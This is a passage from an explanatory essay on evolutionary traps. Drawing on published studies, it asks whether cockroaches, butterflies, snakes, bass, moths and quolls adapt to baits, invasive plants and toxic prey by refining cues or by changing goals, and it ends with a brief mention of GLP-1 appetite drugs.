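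Silverman thought it unlikely that separate receptors for all these sugars had mutated at almost the same time, so he considered two other explanations. One was that a receptor for bitter substances had changed so that sugars could bind to it. If it bound glucose, this could explain the aversion to sucrose and maltose, which contain glucose, but not to fructose. The other was that the receptors worked normally, but a mutation in the central nervous system sent their signals down a pathway that inhibits feeding. This could explain the aversion to all four sugars in the Cincinnati cockroaches. But it didn't fit the glucose-averse cockroaches from elsewhere, which still liked fructose, sucrose and maltose, so Silverman concluded that different populations might have different mechanisms.

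A changed bitter receptor would be another case of reading the cue better, but a change in the brain that made sweetness itself stop the cockroach from eating would be much closer to a change of goal.

Later recordings showed the change in the paraglossae, which are among the mouthparts cockroaches use to taste. Early recordings had seemed to suggest that the change was in the brain, because the maxillary palps, another pair of mouthparts, showed no difference in how they responded to sucrose and glucose.

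More recent work supports the receptor explanation. Wada-Katsumata and Schal collected some cockroaches that refused only fructose and others that refused both fructose and glucose. In both groups, fructose excited the bitter neuron. Breeding experiments showed that the two aversions were independent traits, and crossing a fructose-averse cockroach with a glucose-averse one produced young that refused both sugars. Together with saliva that splits sucrose and maltose, these two traits could explain everything the Cincinnati strain refused.

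This evidence is weaker than the evidence about glucose, because the fructose results were unpublished when Wada-Katsumata and Schal described them, and three years later their laboratory was still investigating the mechanism. Some cockroaches also reportedly avoid baits with galactose, a sugar that contains neither glucose nor fructose. An altered bitter receptor might respond to galactose too, since averse insects reject several chemical relatives of glucose. It would help to offer the Cincinnati strain a food that ordinary cockroaches love but that contains none of these sugars. If the insects ate it eagerly, it would seem much less likely that their brains reject sweetness in general.

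### When the male's gift turns bitter

After the 2013 recordings, Coby Schal told Milius, in *How roaches developed disgust at first bite*, that a distaste for maltose would really surprise him, because males offer it to females during courtship.

A courting male raises his wings to expose glands on his back. The female climbs on and eats their secretion, which contains maltose and a larger sugar called maltotriose. While she eats, he reaches underneath her and grasps her genitals. If she stops too soon, he usually fails. In *Rapid evolution of an adaptive taste polymorphism disrupts courtship behavior*, Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and colleagues (2022) found that averse females started eating the secretion as readily as ordinary females but soon stopped. Saliva released a significant amount of glucose from the secretion within five to ten seconds. Only about half of the averse females mated with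 ordinary males, compared with over 70% of ordinary females.

Adding fructose to the males' secretion made averse females eat for longer and mate more often. Evidently they still had the drive to mate, and the taste had put them off. The aversion protects a cockroach from bait but disrupts mating, because feeding and mating rely on the same taste neurons.

Males of the averse strain are better at courting these females. Their gift contains a fifth as much glucose as an ordinary male's, somewhat less maltose, and two and a half times as much maltotriose, which saliva breaks down more slowly. They also grasp an averse female within about 2.2 seconds, while ordinary males need 3.3 to 3.9. Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and Schal (2023), in *Gustatory polymorphism mediates a new adaptive courtship strategy*, tested whether the gene for glucose aversion also causes these differences. They interbred the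 two strains for eight generations, then split the descendants into a line that accepted glucose and one that refused it. Males from the two lines offered similar gifts and grasped females equally quickly, so the courtship traits don't depend on the aversion gene.

The researchers suggest that the males changed because averse females preferred males whose gifts stayed sweet. That is plausible, but they compared only one averse strain with one ordinary strain, which had lived apart for decades and might have diverged for other reasons. The averse strain had also spent about 150 generations in the laboratory with regular doses of glucose bait. No one knows whether males in people's kitchens have changed in the same way.

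### How the trait fares without bait

Refusing glucose is a handicap when nobody puts out glucose bait. *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes* (Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues, 2017) describes 48 caged populations, each started with ten ordinary and ten glucose-averse adults. For a year, each population got plain rodent food, rodent food with added glucose, rodent food with added fructose, or a choice between the glucose and fructose foods. At the start, half the copies of the gene in each cage were the ordinary version, and a cockroach accepts glucose only if it has two ordinary copies. If both versions were equally good for survival and breeding, about a quarter of the insects (½ × ½) should have accepted glucose.

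Where all the food contained added glucose, the share was already significantly above a quarter after six months. After twelve months it was above a quarter on all four diets. Averse young that had only the glucose food matured more slowly and were less likely to survive.

The decline on the other diets is harder to explain. Mating may have played a part, because ordinary females had young with ordinary males more often than with averse ones. Other genes in the averse strain may also have caused some of the disadvantage. Wada-Katsumata and colleagues later compared averse and ordinary lines they had bred from a mixed background. Both lines survived and developed about equally well on rodent food, and the only significant difference was that averse females mated less successfully.

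The handicap appeared soonest where the cockroaches couldn't avoid glucose, as one would expect if they had lost their appetite for that sugar alone. A general loss of appetite should hurt a cockroach on any diet. The results also suggest that the old bait could become effective again where people stopped using it for long enough, because cockroaches that accept glucose would gradually replace those that refuse it.

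### Whether the cockroaches want something different

The cockroaches still have an appetite for fructose, which is good evidence that they have refined a cue. But the case is less simple than that of the beer bottle, because glucose really is food, whereas a bottle only resembles a female beetle. The cockroaches still can't tell poisoned glucose from clean glucose. They refuse both, and lose real nourishment as a result.

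Jensen and colleagues note that averse cockroaches still refuse strong glucose after 48 hours without food, and that they eat only small amounts of glucose even when they have had nothing else to eat for a long time. If glucose is one of an ordinary cockroach's goals, an averse cockroach has lost that goal and finds glucose disgusting instead of attractive.

The trouble with this argument is that ordinary cockroaches don't seem to pursue glucose in particular. Glucose and fructose excite the same sweet-sensing neuron, and either will start a meal. Of the six sugars that Wada-Katsumata and Schal offered to ordinary females in 2021, the females were least sensitive to glucose. The goal is therefore better described as sweet food than as glucose, and glucose-averse cockroaches still seek sweet food. They have refined the cue they use to find it, though crudely, by rejecting a whole nutrient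 because of the poison that came with it.

After enough refinements of this kind, an animal could behave much as if its goal had changed. Nearly all the sugars in a cockroach's diet contain glucose, fructose or both. A cockroach that is averse to both may still have a full appetite for sweetness but finish almost no sweet food. A researcher who offered it only ordinary foods would find it hard to tell from a cockroach that no longer wanted sugar.

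## Populations followed across generations

The cockroach studies compare insects from before and after a change, but nobody watched the change happen. At Schneider's Meadow in Carson City, Nevada, biologists watched a change over 25 years in a population of Edith's checkerspot, the butterfly that Singer also tested at Frenchman Lake and Sonora Junction. This population evolved into a trap instead of escaping one, and it died out.

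### How a better plant became a trap

Edith's checkerspot has one generation a year. Females at the meadow used to lay eggs on *Collinsia parviflora*, a native annual that withers in early summer. Caterpillars must reach a certain size before going dormant for the winter, and many starved because the plant died too soon. Cattle ranching then brought in ribwort plantain, a European weed that lives much longer. Singer and Parmesan (2018), in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource*, report that caterpillars grew about 18% more slowly on plantain but survived better. In a 1982 field trial, 24% of the eggs on plantain produced caterpillars that reached their second stage of growth, compared with 4% of those on *Collinsia*.

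The butterflies needed no new abilities to use plantain. Caterpillars from populations that had never encountered plantain survived on it as well as the meadow's own caterpillars did. Researchers also tested adult females from those populations. None preferred plantain, but about a fifth accepted it as readily as *Collinsia*, a preference that would stay hidden until plantain arrived.

The share of females at the meadow that preferred plantain rose from about 7% in 1982 to around half by 1990, and every female that Singer tested in 2005 and 2007 preferred it. Genetic differences explained about 90% of the variation in preference within the population. Researchers also raised the offspring of butterflies caught in 1983 and 1990, feeding both groups on *Collinsia*. The 1990 group still preferred plantain more strongly, so the caterpillars' diet alone didn't cause the difference. Singer inevitably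 knew the year when he tested the butterflies, but a rise from 7% to 100% seems too large for his expectations to explain.

In late 2005, after the owner died, the meadow changed hands and the cattle left. The grass grew, and by March 2007 it surrounded 96% of the plantains. This cooled the places where females laid their eggs. Beside exposed plantains, the air at egg height was 13.4°C warmer than a metre up, but beside plantains in grass it was only 6.0°C warmer. Searches between 2008 and 2012 found no butterflies. Singer and Parmesan attribute the extinction to the lush grass, by analogy with European butterflies that disappeared when grazing stopped. *Collinsia* grew on drier ground where the grass didn't crowd it, so they think the population would probably have survived if some females had still laid eggs on it.

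The grass soon thinned out. In 2014 a search of the whole site found nine groups of caterpillars, all on *Collinsia*. The original butterflies had died out, and butterflies that had never been in the trap had replaced them, probably from a population almost 38 km away that had boomed after a fire. A biologist who visited only in 2007 and 2014 would have seen the diet switch from plantain to *Collinsia*, and might have concluded that the original population had evolved its way out of the trap.

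Singer and Parmesan point out that this case doesn't fit the published definitions of a trap, because plantain was the better plant while the preference for it was spreading. Using plantain may even have saved the population after a record frost in 1988, when the survivors lived for a time in a small sheltered area that had no *Collinsia*.

### A new plant for an old goal

If the butterflies' goal is described as finding somewhere to lay eggs, selection changed the cue but not the goal. A female wants either plant, *Collinsia* or plantain, only as a place for her eggs. In 1983, some of the meadow's females would accept only *Collinsia* for one to four hours and then, as they grew readier to lay, accept either plant. One could instead say that the goal changed from *Collinsia* to plantain, but describing the goal as any one plant predicts less of what a female does.

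A different population of the same butterfly gives stronger evidence for this. *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host* (Singer and Parmesan, 2019) describes a population at Rabbit Meadow in California, where loggers cleared patches of forest. The logging killed the butterflies' usual plant, a lousewort that draws food from tree roots. Fires later enriched the soil, and another species of *Collinsia* began to live long enough there to feed caterpillars. Butterflies moved into the clearings, and between 1984 and 1989 the preference for lousewort weakened among those that grew up there.

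A female goes through several steps to lay her eggs, with a separate response at each. Only one response clearly evolved:

| Step | What lousewort users do | What works on *Collinsia* | Clear change in the clearings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a plant by sight | Land on lousewort and its lookalikes | Land on *Collinsia* | No |
| Tasting it | Prefer lousewort | Prefer *Collinsia* | Yes, towards *Collinsia* |
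| Choosing among *Collinsia* plants | Prefer withering ones | Prefer blooming ones | No |
| Placing the eggs | Drop to the ground and feel for the plant's base | Lay about 5 cm up | No |
| Deciding how many to lay | 39 to 52 at a time | 5 to 7 at a time | No |

These females kept landing on a member of the daisy family that resembles lousewort, tasting it and flying off, which suggests that they had not acquired *Collinsia* as a goal. Parmesan's team collected newly emerged females from a clearing and waited until they were ready to lay on either plant. Of those released among lousewort in the forest, 89% laid eggs, after searching for 11 minutes on average. Only 20% of those released among *Collinsia* in the clearing laid eggs, after an average search of 29 minutes.

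So selection seems to have altered one response to one cue without reorganising the rest of the behaviour around a new aim. But Singer and Parmesan didn't measure the other steps repeatedly, so they could have missed small changes.

The butterflies' preference for withering plants, one of the steps that had not changed, did more harm as the *Collinsia* in the clearings declined. About 12% of caterpillar groups died because their plant did in the mid-1980s, compared with 61% in an experiment in 2002 and 2003. By then the butterflies had disappeared from the clearings, although *Collinsia* could still have supported them. Researchers brought in females from a population long used to the plant and had them lay eggs there, and the young survived better than local young did on either plant.

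There are four tests for distinguishing better cue reading from a changed goal, and the checkerspot work covers two well. Some populations had never encountered plantain, so it served as a new stimulus, and Singer's method tracks how a female's choices change as her drive to lay builds up. Researchers also offered the old plant beside the new one, but this measures which plant females prefer and could miss a change in how eager they were to lay at all. None of the studies recorded the butterflies' nerve activity.

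### Why some populations stay trapped

Edith's checkerspot switches host plants unusually readily. In *A poison'd chalice tale*, Singer counts six separate host switches in 50 years of study. The population at Schneider's Meadow had plenty of inherited variation in host preference for selection to act on, and an experiment on spider mites suggests what can happen without such variation.

Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, set up twelve populations of mites from a stock that had lived on tomato for many generations. In each generation they put 100 females from each population on a small bridge between a tomato leaf and a cucumber leaf, waited a day, and bred only from those on the required plant. The required plant was always tomato for four populations, always cucumber for another four, and alternated for the rest. This is about as strong as selection on a choice can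 be, yet after ten generations none of the groups had convincingly changed, and the mites still tended to choose cucumber.

Meanwhile, choosing cucumber had become a mistake. Females had reproduced about equally well on the two plants at the start, but by the end they did better on tomato, where the researchers had bred every generation. Mortier and Bonte suspect that the preference didn't evolve because the mites had too little inherited variation in it. Upbringing did affect preference, since mites raised on tomato chose tomato more often than mites raised on cucumber. A trap based on a preference shaped by upbringing could fade without genetic change, because some mites will land on the better plant by chance and their young will then tend to choose it.

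*Pieris macdunnoughii*, a white butterfly of the Rocky Mountains, lays eggs on field pennycress, a Eurasian mustard that kills its caterpillars, and a lack of variation can't explain why. The plant has grown in the region for about 150 years. In *Novel host unmasks heritable variation in plant preference within an insect population*, Steward, Epanchin-Niell and Boggs (2022) caught females near Gothic, Colorado, and gave them a choice between pennycress and a native mustard. They then bred from these females and tested their daughters and granddaughters. The tendency to choose pennycress ran in families, weakly but significantly. They measured this tendency by counting eggs laid in cages, which Singer criticises for mixing preference with readiness to lay, so the daughters may have partly inherited a difference in readiness rather than in preference.

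A second possible obstacle is that the two plants attract the butterfly in the same way. Both belong to the mustard family, whose members contain sharp-tasting compounds called glucosinolates that egg-laying females respond to. If a female could avoid pennycress only by responding less to a shared compound, she would also miss good plants. Steward and Boggs (2020), in *Experience may outweigh cue similarity in maintaining a persistent host‐plant‐based evolutionary trap*, tested this explanation and found that preferences for the two plants were uncorrelated. The most abundant glucosinolate strongly stimulates egg-laying, but it wasn't a major reason for preferring either plant.

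Females could therefore evolve to avoid pennycress without giving up the native mustard. Signal detection theory would call this better discrimination, but selection hasn't made it universal, so we shouldn't assume that a population will refine a cue whenever it could.

Several other explanations remain. In spatial models of one population, the mistake reduces fitness by only about 3%, so selection may be too weak to overcome chance changes in gene frequency or the arrival of butterflies from places without pennycress. The genes that reduce the preference may also be harmful in some other way. Steward and Boggs favour a role for experience, because encounters with plants altered the butterflies' later preferences. A wild female that often meets native mustards may make fewer mistakes than her inborn preference would suggest. If so, learning would protect the population but also weaken selection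 against the preference.

A change in the caterpillars could also provide an escape. *The Persistent Maladaptation of Pieris macdunnoughii* traces many of their deaths to starvation, because they are reluctant to start eating pennycress. Sinigrin, one of the compounds that stimulate females to lay eggs, makes the leaves even less acceptable to caterpillars. Those that overcame this reluctance might survive on the plant without any change in their mothers' behaviour, depending on what else the plant contains.

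Some adaptation may already be under way. In *Local adaptation of a native herbivore to a lethal invasive plant*, Ravikanthachari, Steward and Boggs (2023) compared whole genomes and found that some gene variants differed in frequency between habitats with and without the lethal plant, even within a single population. It isn't clear from these differences alone whether the females have become choosier or the caterpillars hardier.

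A related butterfly, the West Virginia white, faces a similar trap in garlic mustard. *Larval nutrition, temperature, and geographic divergence of Pieris butterflies* reports that a population exposed to the plant responded to it the same way as an unexposed one. It also found that egg-laying preference depended strongly on the time of year. In *The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap*, another native butterfly preferred its own host early in the flight season and garlic mustard a week later. A difference between populations tested in different weeks could therefore be due to the season rather than evolution.

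### Black snakes that refuse toads

Red-bellied black snakes in Australia feed mainly on frogs. Cane toads, introduced in 1935, carry a heart poison that kills most black snakes that eat a large toad. Phillips and Shine (2006), in *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, caught 12 snakes from places where toads had lived for 40 to 60 years and 12 from places that toads hadn't reached. They cut out the toads' main poison glands, then offered each snake a dead frog and a dead toad, three days apart and in random order. All 24 snakes ate the frog. Six of the snakes from toad-free places also ate the toad, but none of the snakes from places with toads did.

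Offering the snakes frogs as well makes the test much more informative than counting refused toads alone. The snakes that refused toads still ate frogs, which suggests that they had become more selective in responding to the cue without losing their appetite. But a test with one frog per snake can detect only a severe loss of appetite. A snake that used to eat three frogs a week and now wanted two would probably still have eaten the one it was offered.

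The frog also lives alongside black snakes at every site in the study, so the result doesn't show whether the snakes came to reject toads in particular or became wary of all unfamiliar prey, which would be a much broader change. Phillips and Shine used an unfamiliar lizard in another experiment, but only with snakes from toad-free places. Offering the same lizard to the toad-exposed snakes would have been a useful novel-stimulus test.

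That other experiment tested whether snakes learn to refuse toads after a bad experience. Sixteen snakes from toad-free areas ate mice and lizards for several weeks. Each then got one mouse or lizard laced with enough toad poison to cut the snake's swimming speed by more than half for over a day. Afterwards the snakes ate that kind of prey as readily as before. Phillips and Shine concluded that the snakes' refusal to eat toads had probably evolved, in fewer than 23 generations.

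They acknowledge that the exposed snakes may instead have evolved to learn faster. Those snakes were caught in the wild and could have met a small toad before capture, whereas the learning experiment used only snakes whose ancestors had never needed to avoid toads. The idea is plausible, since *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* reports that fish that live alongside cane toads are better at learning to avoid them. Raising young snakes from areas with and without toads, and keeping them all away from toads, would help show whether the exposed snakes are born refusing toads or learn to refuse them faster.

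The snakes' bodies had changed too. Phillips and Shine gave 41 snakes a measured dose of poison and timed them swimming round a pool before and after it. Snakes from places with toads slowed less, and the longer toads had been present, the less the snakes slowed. Repeated small doses didn't make other snakes more resistant, so this difference had probably evolved as well.

Resistance shouldn't keep rising in snakes that don't eat toads, so it may have risen mostly in the early years, before refusal became common. But if each snake still has to learn to avoid toads by eating one, more resistant snakes would be more likely to survive doing so. The feeding trial can't show which explanation is right, because every exposed snake behaved the same way. Of the four tests, Phillips and Shine ran only part of one, checking that the snakes still ate ordinary food. They didn't vary hunger or record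 from nerves.

### Bass that are harder to catch

The best candidate for a weakened drive comes from largemouth bass, some of which are much easier to hook than others. According to Scientific American, anglers had caught some fish in one research pond up to 16 times in a year, but when biologists drained it in the 1980s, about 200 of the 1,700 fish had never taken a hook. The biologists bred one line from easily caught fish and another from fish that were hard to catch. David Philipp and colleagues reported in 2009 that the trait had a realised heritability of 0.15, meaning that each generation moved by about 15% of the gap between the chosen parents and the average fish.

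Male bass guard their nests for several weeks, fanning the eggs and chasing off predators. For *Recreational fishing selectively captures individuals with the highest fitness potential* (2012), Sutter, Suski and colleagues put 48 males from the two lines into six ponds with ordinary females. Compared with males from the other line, those from the hard-to-catch line spent more time away from their nests, scored an average of 36% lower on parental care, and struck at hookless lures less than half as often.

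The lures stood in for egg predators, so a male that ignored one might have cared less about intruders or been better at recognising a lure. But males from the hard-to-catch line also fanned their eggs less, and fanning doesn't require recognising lures. We would expect both differences if the drive to protect the young had weakened.

Another explanation is that the hard-to-catch fish are less active, since they have lower metabolic rates. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier studies that make this less likely, because the two lines swam about the same amount in ponds. Loss of appetite doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since the easily caught fish may, if anything, eat fewer items of food.

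Sutter and colleagues compared the two lines with each other but not with unselected males. Their comparison therefore does not rule out that breeding from the most easily caught fish made that line unusually aggressive, while the other line stayed close to normal. In that case, part of the difference would come from a stronger drive in the easily caught line.

The mathematical models suggest that weakening a drive is harmful when the drive has other uses, and the results from these fish support this. The researchers drained the ponds in autumn and used genetic tests to identify the fathers of 1,189 young bass. Males from the easily caught line had fathered 62% of them, and large males did best. In a heavily fished lake, the advantage could reverse, because a male that attacks a lure leaves his eggs unguarded even if the angler puts him back.

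Breeding for wariness of hooks affected parental care because the biologists chose parents by how often anglers caught them, which favoured any inherited trait that lowered the count. Better recognition of lures would have done less harm, but if bass vary more in aggression than in their ability to recognise lures, selection will change aggression more. Anglers also use many kinds of lure, so recognising one of them may not help a fish much.

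Sutter and colleagues tested the response in its original setting, where males were defending eggs in a nest, and found it weaker in hard-to-catch males. This is the most informative of the four tests for this case. They didn't vary the fish's hunger or record from their nerves, and a lure without a hook is hardly a new stimulus. Placing a live egg predator behind glass near the nest would show whether hard-to-catch males also respond less to real threats.

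It is harder to tell whether ordinary fishing has the same effect on wild bass. *Fisheries induced evolution in largemouth bass* accepts that learning may explain some of the shift towards less aggressive behaviour. In three lakes described in *Freshwater protected areas can preserve high-performance phenotypes*, anglers caught bass 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast inside protected areas as outside, though this may be partly because there were more fish inside. The fish inside also had lower resting metabolic rates, whereas in the bred lines the easily caught fish had higher metabolic rates. The bred lines may therefore be a poor guide to how fishing changes metabolism in the wild.

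Results from other species are mixed. Klefoth, Skov and colleagues (2017), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of vulnerability to hook‐and‐line fishing*, identify boldness as the main target of selection by anglers in carp. Yet *Does parental angling selection affect the behavior or metabolism of brown trout* found that among hatchery trout, offspring of fish that had avoided capture explored a new place more readily than offspring of captured fish. Among trout from a wild population, one measure of exploration showed the opposite.

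A fish could also seem shyer because it is more cautious or because it has a smaller appetite, which produced the same refusals in the worked case. Feeding shy and bold fish in a tank where they had long been safe would distinguish these explanations.

### Town moths that fly less to lamps

Small ermine moths are a less certain case. In 2016 Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert reported that moths from brightly lit towns flew to a lamp less often than moths from dark countryside. They had collected young caterpillars from ten populations and raised them under the same conditions, so the adults hadn't learned to avoid lamps by living near them. Altermatt and Ebert also expected the town moths to be less mobile, which fits the smaller wings that Van de Schoot and colleagues later found.

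The lamp experiment used only the original lure and none of the four tests. If the town moths have changed only in how they respond to light, they should fly as much as country moths when the lamp is off. If they fly less in the dark too, the change is broader, but it still needn't be a change of goal. A moth with small wings may be as driven to reach a mate as any other but worse at getting there. Researchers could release male moths at different distances from a female's scent. Males with a weaker drive should respond less even at close range, while poor fliers should fall behind mainly over long distances.

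## Learned aversions and reduced appetite within one lifetime

A single bad meal can change how an individual responds to a lure, whereas selection takes generations to change how a population responds. Drugs can now also weaken a drive directly, by lowering people's appetite. Comparing learned aversions with the effects of these drugs is useful because researchers know roughly what they altered in each case. An animal that gets sick after eating toad has learned something about toads, while a person taking one of these drugs hasn't had a bad experience with any particular food.

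### When experience can free an animal

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* divides traps by how many chances an animal gets. In a single-opportunity trap, the mistake is fatal or the animal makes that choice only once in its life, so the outcome depends on its first response. In a multiple-opportunity trap, the animal gets more chances but may still not learn.

An animal may fail to learn an aversion because the harm can be hard to connect with its cause. Male house finches prefer to feed near diseased birds, and a finch that later falls ill is unlikely to link the illness to the birds it ate with. The lure may also be rewarding. Gannets follow fishing boats to eat discarded fish, which is an easy meal for an adult but poor food for its chicks. To escape, a gannet would have to learn to avoid something that feeds it. Gannets fell into this trap by learning that boats meant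 food.

An animal that has always found a kind of food good on average but unreliable from day to day may treat several bad meals as bad luck and keep eating it. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement effect.

Many animals have evolved to connect a taste with nausea after a single experience, even when the nausea comes hours later. Conservationists have tried to use this response, called conditioned taste aversion, to turn a trap that gives an animal only one chance into one it can survive and learn from.

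### Danger and disgust

An animal may refuse a flavour because it expects something bad to follow, or because the flavour itself has become unpleasant. In 1970 the psychologists John Garcia, Robert Kovner and Kenneth Green showed that rats can learn to expect harm after a flavour without coming to dislike the flavour itself. Rats learned to use a flavour as a warning of electric shock in a shuttle box, which has two compartments that a rat can run between. In their home cages, where no shock had ever followed, they drank the same flavour as readily as before. Rats that had been ill after drinking a flavour avoided it at home as well.

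Researchers can't always tell from how much a rat drinks which kind of learning has taken place. The psychologist Linda Parker used a test in which the rat doesn't choose whether to drink. A thin tube delivers the solution straight into its mouth while a camera records its face. Rats gape, opening their mouths wide, in response to bitter tastes and lick in response to sweet ones. When rats had received a sweet solution before an injection of lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea, they later gaped at the solution as if it were bitter. They also drank less of a solution they had received before amphetamine or cocaine, but they didn't gape at it. In another experiment, a drug that relieves nausea reduced rats' gaping at a flavour paired with lithium but didn't stop them from avoiding it.

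Parker concluded that avoidance and disgust are different processes, and that disgust depends on nausea. Both are cue refinement, since the rats still drink other things. An expectation of shock may apply only where shocks happen, but a flavour that has become disgusting is disgusting wherever the rat tastes it. A rat made sick after drinking sugar responds to it much like a glucose-averse cockroach, though the rat learns this response in an afternoon rather than inheriting it.

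### Whether coyotes stop killing or only stop eating

A predator usually tastes its prey only after attacking it, so disgust may come too late to save the prey. Whether it does was the central dispute over attempts to protect sheep from coyotes. In 1974 Carl Gustavson, Garcia and two colleagues gave captive coyotes lamb or rabbit meat treated with lithium chloride. They reported that after one or two such meals, the coyotes stopped attacking that kind of prey but would still attack the other.

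Others had less success. In 1983 the wildlife biologist R. J. Burns reported that coyotes that had learned to refuse treated bait still killed sheep. Such failures may occur because lithium chloride tastes salty, so a coyote could learn to avoid salted meat rather than sheep, although Burns had tried to hide the taste by enclosing the salt in tiny capsules. O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010), in *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, nevertheless count the coyote work among the method's successes, citing a review that Gustavson co-wrote.

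Both sets of results make sense if attacking and eating respond to different cues. The sight of a running sheep might still set off a chase in a coyote that finds mutton disgusting. Similarly, the rats that had become ill after drinking sugar solution cut back on the action closest to the sugar but not on the earlier one. A coyote might keep chasing sheep until it had caught one and found it disgusting. By then it would already have bitten the sheep, which is what the farmer needs to prevent.

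Kelly, Phillips and Webb (2018), in *Taste overshadows less salient cues to elicit food aversion in endangered marsupial*, describe the same difficulty with predators that eat toxic prey. Managers want a predator to associate sickness with the prey's appearance or smell, so that it stays away. But when several cues occur together, the predator may learn mostly about the strongest one, in this case taste.

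### Teaching predators about toads

The northern quoll, a cat-sized marsupial, is one of the Australian predators that cane toads kill. Some of its populations died out soon after toads arrived. O'Donnell and colleagues worked with young quolls from a captive breeding programme at a wildlife park near Darwin. They gave 31 quolls one dead toad each. The toads weighed less than two grams, too small to kill a quoll, and were laced with thiabendazole, a worming drug that causes nausea. Another 31 got no toad.

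A day or two later, the researchers offered some of the quolls a small live toad. Only one of 19 trained quolls bit the toad, and it let go at once. Four of 15 untrained quolls attacked, all of them males. The tests differed slightly because the untrained quolls met the toad behind mesh to keep them from learning by tasting it.

The researchers then released all 62 quolls where toads were common and tracked them by radio. Within hours, they saw four untrained quolls attack large toads, go into convulsions and die. Toads killed at least five of the 17 untrained males and two of the 15 trained males. The researchers could not confirm that toads killed any females. With so few animals, the difference between the two groups of males could be due to chance.

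The stronger statistical evidence comes from estimates of apparent daily survival, which were 0.88 for trained and 0.58 for untrained males, and 0.94 for trained and 0.84 for untrained females. These figures understate true survival because they count quolls that left the area as deaths. At 0.88 a day, a trained male would have a 28% chance of still being alive and present after ten days. The estimates support the training but don't show exactly how many lives it saved.

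The two trained males that died had attacked large toads. Either the drug hadn't made them sick enough, or they hadn't connected a big, moving, noisy toad with the tiny dead one from their training, so it may have seemed new to them.

*Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level* (Indigo, 2023) describes a much larger trial that went badly. It used baits to try to train wild quolls in the Kimberley region of Western Australia to avoid toads before the toads arrived. Camera traps tracked three populations that received baits and four that didn't. After the toads came, quoll numbers fell by 65% at the unbaited sites and by 94% at the baited sites.

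Further trials suggested that most quolls lose their aversion within 120 days. That could explain why the baits failed to help, but not why the populations given them did worse. The researchers hadn't assigned sites at random, so the two groups may have differed in some other way. The dose of thiabendazole may also have been too low. Indigo suspects that earlier studies overestimated how long training lasts because some of their quolls had an inborn aversion to toads.

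Pettit and colleagues, in *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist*, found that about 40% of monitor lizards from places without toads refused a toad's leg, although they readily ate harmless food. A researcher who trained these lizards and then saw them refuse toad could wrongly credit the training for caution they already had.

Trials with monitors, large lizards that Australians call goannas, suggest that how the animals are trained matters. In *Ecological immunization* (Ward-Fear, 2016), researchers offered small live toads to wild yellow-spotted monitors before the main toad invasion arrived. Nine of the 16 trained lizards survived longer than 110 days, compared with only one of 31 untrained ones. One trained lizard was still alive after 482 days.

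Ward-Fear (2016) also compared two ways of training lizards, with live young toads and with toad sausages. Both soon made lizards refuse live toads, but only the lizards trained with live toads survived longer in the wild than untrained ones. The refusal test therefore did not reveal this difference. A lizard that eats a sausage cannot connect sickness with a hopping animal. Pettit and colleagues mention that some sausage-trained monitors later ate toads, so their aversion may also have faded or been inconsistent.

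Adult toads usually reach a new area before young ones, according to Scientific American, so the first toad a monitor meets is likely to be deadly. Researchers reversed this order by releasing eggs, tadpoles and young toads ahead of the adults. Monitors stayed abundant at three sites that received these "teacher toads", while their numbers collapsed at four nearby sites that didn't, according to The Conversation's *We can't eradicate deadly cane toads*. Once the invading adults breed, new generations of lizards can learn from their young. This may be why monitors avoid toads for decades after an invasion, though evolved avoidance, as in black snakes, could also contribute.

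Animals can learn to avoid a toxic food without eating less overall. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024), in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, put out 2,395 toad carcasses in four river gorges after removing the poison and adding a chemical that causes nausea. Wild freshwater crocodiles quickly learned to leave the toads alone but kept eating chicken baits. This is good evidence that their appetite hadn't fallen, but it doesn't show how they would treat an unfamiliar toxic animal or a frog that looks rather like a toad.

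### Pike that refuse spinners but not fish

Anglers have unintentionally run many novel-stimulus tests. Beukema (1970) did something similar under controlled conditions, fishing for tagged pike in a pond with either a spinner (a shiny artificial lure) or a small live fish. Each pike went back into the pond after capture. Once the spinner had caught about half the pike, it caught very few more, and it rarely caught the same fish twice. Live bait remained just as effective, even after intensive fishing with both.

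The pike evidently still wanted to eat fish. They had learned to avoid spinners, or at least few were still willing to bite them. But pike caught on live bait seemed to learn nothing, since live bait caught them again about as often as one would expect if capture had no effect. A small fish on a hook looks much like any other small fish, and most small fish are safe to eat. A pike that avoided them all would lose its main food, but it loses little by rejecting anything that looks like a spinner.

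How the pike learned is less clear. Kuparinen, Klefoth and Arlinghaus (2010), in *Abiotic and fishing-related correlates of angling catch rates in pike (Esox lucius)*, report that Beukema's fish came to avoid artificial lures whether or not they had been hooked. Those that had escaped capture might have learned from watching others, or from striking at the spinner and missing. They may also have been less interested in spinners from the start, in which case the fish that were easiest to catch had been caught first. In a natural German lake where anglers mostly used artificial lures, Kuparinen and colleagues found that heavy fishing over the previous two days reduced catches, though disturbance could produce this effect without any learning.

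In one experiment, largemouth bass did not seem to learn from other bass how to avoid being caught. Researchers placed 152 inexperienced bass in ponds with other bass, some of which had already faced anglers (University of Illinois, 2019). The inexperienced bass were equally easy to catch whether or not their companions had faced anglers. Catches fell steadily over 12 fishing sessions, which suggests that the bass had to learn from their own experience.

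The researchers then changed the lure's colour and caught more bass at first, but the catch soon fell again. Switching to a spinnerbait, a quite different kind of lure, raised catches much more, though they dropped within four sessions. The bass's learned avoidance carried over more to a lure that differed only in colour than to one of another type. This fits cue refinement and would be hard to explain if the bass had lost their drive to strike. Fish'n Canada's *Do Fish Learn from Being Caught?* says that Beukema also improved his catch of pike by changing the colour of a band on the spinner.

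### Lowering the appetite itself

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* gives people's attraction to sugar and fat as an example of an evolutionary trap. It was once hard to get too much of either. A person can know exactly what is in a doughnut and still want it, so reading the cue better doesn't necessarily help.

GLP-1 drugs reduce appetite by imitating glucagon-like peptide-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal and that acts partly on the brain. Semaglutide and liraglutide are examples, and tirzepatide also imitates a second gut hormone.

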